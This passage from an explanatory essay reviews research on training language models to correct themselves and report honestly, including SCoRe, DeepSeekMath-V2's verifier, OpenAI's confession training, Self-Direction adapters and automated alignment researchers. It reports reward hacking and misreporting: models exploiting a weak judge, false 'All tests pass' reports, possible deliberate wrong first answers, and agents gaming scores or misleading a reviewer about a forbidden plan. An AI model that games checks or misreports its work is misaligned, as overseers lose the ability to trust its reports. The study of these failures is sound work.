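The obvious method is to collect examples of mistakes followed by corrections and train a model to produce similar text. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics problems. The model answered a problem, was told that its solution might contain an error, and answered again without knowing whether its first answer was right.

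The researchers built two sets of examples, one containing only cases where the model had successfully corrected itself and the other pairing wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The table includes their method, SCoRe, for comparison. Its fix and damage rates are calculated from the published figures, which give the changed answers as a share of all problems.

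| Training | First answers right | Second answers right | Fix rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same pairs and unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
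| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

A model trained only on successful corrections still changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones, because none of its training examples began with a right answer. Adding such examples made the models less likely to change their answers, and one no longer corrected any wrong answers or spoiled any right ones. Kumar and colleagues compared the text of the first and second answers and found that the trained models often made no edits.

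The examples also taught the model to fix the wrong mistakes, because they came from the model before training, and the trained model makes different ones. In a programming test, a model trained on pairs repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs from an older model, up from 47.3% before training. But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, so testing it only on stored mistakes would have made the training look successful.

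### Rewarding the improvement

In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model therefore practises on the mistakes it currently makes. This practice alone doesn't teach it to correct them, because it can score just as well on the training problems by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning soon did this.

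SCoRe avoids this in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can't raise its score by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to improve on it. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also gets a bonus:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here *r₁* and *r₂* are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the second answer scores 3 for correcting a mistake, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

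The bonus could teach a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 points in total, while two right answers earn only 2. Results in mathematics showed no sign of this. The accuracy of first answers was 60.0% with or without the bonus, and the bonus raised the accuracy of second answers from 62.6% to 64.4%.

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 percentage points. Revising raised SCoRe's accuracy by 4.4 points but lowered the original model's by 11.2, so most of the improvement comes from the model no longer making its answers worse. A model they trained only to give one good answer got 61.8% right. SCoRe's second answers beat that by 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 test problems, but it had to write two answers to do so. The benefit was larger in programming, where revision raised accuracy from 52.4%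 to 64.6%.

Revision also made better use of a fixed number of attempts. Taking the most common answer from 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions and revising each once raised it by 10.5. But Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision, so later rounds might help less.

Developers have since applied reinforcement learning to much longer reasoning, in which a model can correct itself before it answers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding correct final answers took models from poor results to nearly perfect ones in some mathematics competitions within a year. This improvement fits Tsui's finding that reasoning models had little or no self-correction blind spot. But a model rewarded only for its final answer can earn the reward with bad reasoning. According to Shao and colleagues, models trained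 this way often approve incorrect proofs, even ones with obvious flaws.

### Rewarding an accurate grade

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that writes mathematical proofs and grades them. DeepSeek first trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scores 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs.

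The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but justifying it with faults that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. Multiplying the reward by this judgement raised the average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96, without making the verifier's scores less accurate.

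The model that writes the proofs had a different problem. It could repair a proof when the verifier pointed out a fault, but when it had to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to cover both the proof and the assessment:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

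R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. R_Y, also written *s*, is the verifier's score for the proof, and *s′* is the model's own grade. R_meta is the quality of the model's self-criticism. The rewards below assume that the layout is right and the self-criticism is fully sound.

| Verifier's score | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
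| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a model's proof fails, the model always gets a higher reward for admitting the failure than for claiming success, but the reward is much higher if it corrects the proof before submitting it. This gives the model an incentive to look for errors while it can still fix them.

The reward depends on the verifier's score, though. If the verifier overlooks a flaw and gives the proof a 1, a model that reports the flaw and grades itself 0 gets a reward of 0.76, while one that claims the proof is perfect gets 1. The method therefore rewards honesty only about flaws the verifier detects. To address this, Shao and colleagues kept improving the verifier by having it analyse each difficult new proof many times and running further checks to confirm the faults it reported. This process replaced the human graders entirely in the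 last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

To test repeated self-checking, DeepSeek gave the model 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote a proof, graded it and revised it for up to eight attempts, stopping early if it gave itself full marks. The average quality of the proofs rose substantially when the model was allowed more attempts. Across 32 runs per problem, the proofs it graded highest were much better than average. DeepSeek's own verifier judged the proofs in this test, so it could have missed the same errors as the model.

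Human experts graded proofs from a version that used more computation. The model kept a pool of proofs for each problem, checked each proof 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It scored 99.0% on the basic set and 61.9% on the advanced set of a separate collection of proof problems, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*. When it didn't fully solve a competition problem, it usually identified the faults in its proof.

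This is strong evidence that training can improve self-assessment, at least for proofs. Self-assessment may be harder to improve for an agent's work in general. A proof contains nearly everything a reader needs to judge it, but someone reading the charity's export function can't tell that the application stores partial refunds somewhere else.

### Confessions

DeepSeek rewards the work and the self-assessment together, while OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards them separately. After answering, the model is instructed to write a "confession" that lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. Another model scores the confession only for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to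 cheating keeps any reward it gained by cheating.

Four OpenAI researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare rewarding a model for honesty alone to giving it an anonymous tip line where it can turn itself in and collect a reward. They expect this reward to be harder to exploit than the usual kind, which combines several goals.

One example shows the kind of false claim that agents put in work reports. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, but the first sentence, marked "(12)", has only 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

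OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks that encourage misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage counts all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If it had broken them half the time, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore suited to shortcuts the model knows it took, such as skipped tests. The charity's agent could confess that it ran only six tests, but not that it mishandled partial refunds, because it never noticed them.

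The method also leaves the main answer unchanged, and a coding agent's work report is usually part of that answer. Smyth and colleagues found misleading statements in such reports. Confession training would help a user only if the harness requested the confession and showed it to them. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

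### Keeping a lesson after the session ends

An agent that admits or repairs a mistake may repeat it in a later session, because each new session starts from the same model. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Direction, which stores each lesson in a small addition to the model.

The process starts when something outside the agent, such as a hidden test or a user, shows that the agent has failed. The agent learns only the general kind of failure, such as a wrong answer or too many steps. It reviews its transcript and writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done. Training on these examples produces an adapter, a set of extra numbers that can be loaded alongside the original model without changing it. An adapter takes about eight minutes to train on one powerful graphics processor and is at most about 0.02% of the model's size.

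The agent then tries the task again with the adapter. If it fails, it removes the adapter and makes one last attempt. When the agent fails a later task, a program compares that task's description with those of earlier tasks and can load a stored adapter if it finds a similar one.

Most of the tests used Qwen3.6-27B, a model anybody can download. The agent could make up to three attempts at each task, so the fairest comparison is with three ordinary attempts.

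| Type of task | First attempt | With Self-Direction | Solved at least once in three ordinary attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research (GAIA) | 38.8% | 55.8% | 49.7% |
| Command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 51.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Office tools (Claw-Eval) | 64.4% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Web browser (MiniWoB++) | 42% | 54% | 55% |

Self-Direction showed a clear advantage over trying again only on the research tasks. It did need fewer attempts, though, averaging 1.5 to 2.1 per task on the first three collections. It also can't turn a success into a failure, because the outside verdict stops the process as soon as the agent succeeds.

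The more important test was whether the agent repeated its mistakes. Kansal and colleagues gave the agent 185 tasks it had failed, three more times each, with up to two attempts each time. They compared retries that used stored lessons with ordinary retries. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of task | Earlier mistakes | Solved the first time, retries / lessons | Solved all three times, retries / lessons |
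|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 101 | 22 / 28 | 7 / 20 |
| Command line | 44 | 12 / 13 | 6 / 7 |
| Office tools | 40 | 8 / 11 | 5 / 8 |
| All | 185 | 42 / 52 | 18 / 35 |

The lessons nearly doubled the number of mistakes that the agent consistently avoided, but 13 of the 17 extra successes came from the research tasks and only one from the command-line tasks. Even with the lessons, the agent failed at least once on 150 of the 185 tasks.

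Some lessons helped with new tasks. After storing 28 adapters from easy research questions, the agent solved 44 of 86 harder ones, compared with 35 on its first attempt and the 37 that two ordinary attempts would have solved.

Training a model on new material can make it worse at other things. Self-Direction guards against this by using the original model for every first attempt and loading an adapter only after a failure. Kansal and colleagues tested whether it would load lessons from an unrelated collection of tasks. With a strict enough similarity threshold, it loaded none in 370 cases. When they lowered the threshold, success on the research and command-line tasks held up until the threshold was very low, after which unrelated lessons sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

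A wrong lesson can do harm. When the researchers loaded the least similar adapter, the agent recovered from 9.6% of its failures on the research tasks, fewer than with an ordinary retry. With the usual process, it recovered from 27.7%. These results show that the agent can avoid using unrelated lessons, but not that an adapter leaves the model's other abilities intact while it is in use.

Written notes are a simpler alternative. An agent that kept its lessons in a text file recovered from 18.1% of these failures. People can read the notes and a different model can use them, while an adapter works only with the model it was made for. The system in *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also does not change the model. It uses past failures to decide which kind of help to offer after the next one, such as a rule against invalid actions or instructions for a tool.

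Self-Direction couldn't have started on the charity's first export, because every test passed and nobody had reported a failure.

### When one model repairs another

Models can also design the training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, excessive agreement with users, and answering confidently instead of admitting uncertainty. The agents worked on five small models from other developers, such as Qwen3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, rather than on Claude itself.

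For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, described a training method, and submitted its code to a monitor. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see each other's results and build on them.

The researchers scored each training method by how far it closed the gap between the original model's results and perfect results on several tests. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

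The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. These methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The human researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

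The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. That limit matters because the agents need a test to improve against, and unnoticed failures don't have one yet.

One experiment came closer to self-repair, although it involved one model repairing another from the same company. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a broad audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet had been trying to raise the early version's score on that same audit, so the result may overstate how much behaviour improved elsewhere.

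### When the reward depends on the report

Training can also make reports worse. Suppose a developer trains the charity's agent by having another model read each final report and score how well the work seems to have gone. In one attempt, the agent ends with "All tests pass." In another, it writes the same code but reports that it ran only six of the 146 tests. The first report will probably score higher, so training makes reports like it more common. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

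Advani found that judges gave higher completion scores to conversations with confident closing phrases, which suggests that a reward based on such scores could easily go wrong. OpenAI saw a similar effect in training when it deliberately used a weaker model as the judge. The trained model learned to exploit the weak judge, which rated its answers as increasingly accurate even as they became less accurate according to a stronger one.

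In a few cases in the study by Chen and colleagues, agents tried to make a description more reassuring. Of 1,601 methods, a monitor flagged 39 as cheating, some in more than one way. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a test, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. One agent planned to defend its data as "a generic pressure pattern" although it recognised that the data copied one of the tests. The agents had not been trained in a way that rewarded misleading descriptions, so these cases show only that an agent may write a slanted description when it needs a reviewer's approval.

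OpenAI's experiment also provides the best evidence against the danger. The same weak judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate as its answers got worse. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken its instructions. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with supporting evidence is easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy the judge.

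A model that confessed every time would also reach 100% on that measure, so the rate of false confessions matters too. But the result shows that training with a weak judge doesn't always teach a model to hide its faults. The model was rewarded separately for its answer and its confession. It could raise its score for the answer by appearing to succeed, while admitting failure could only help its score for the confession. An ordinary work report is more like the answer than the confession, because users and developers usually want to read that the job is done.

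None of these experiments trained a coding agent on its work reports and compared a judge that saw only the report with one that also saw the transcript, so the size of the danger for such agents is unknown. Chen and colleagues' safeguards suggest a way to reduce it. Their monitors read the code as well as the description, and the final score came from testing the trained model. No agent that tried to mislead the reviewer produced a method that reached the top three for its task.

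A developer could apply the same principle to the charity's agent. A program would compare what the agent reported about its testing with the transcript, and the agent would earn a separate reward for accuracy, whether or not the tests passed. This would discourage the agent from reporting "All tests pass" after running only six. But an accurate report would still earn the full accuracy reward even if none of the 146 tests covered a partial refund.
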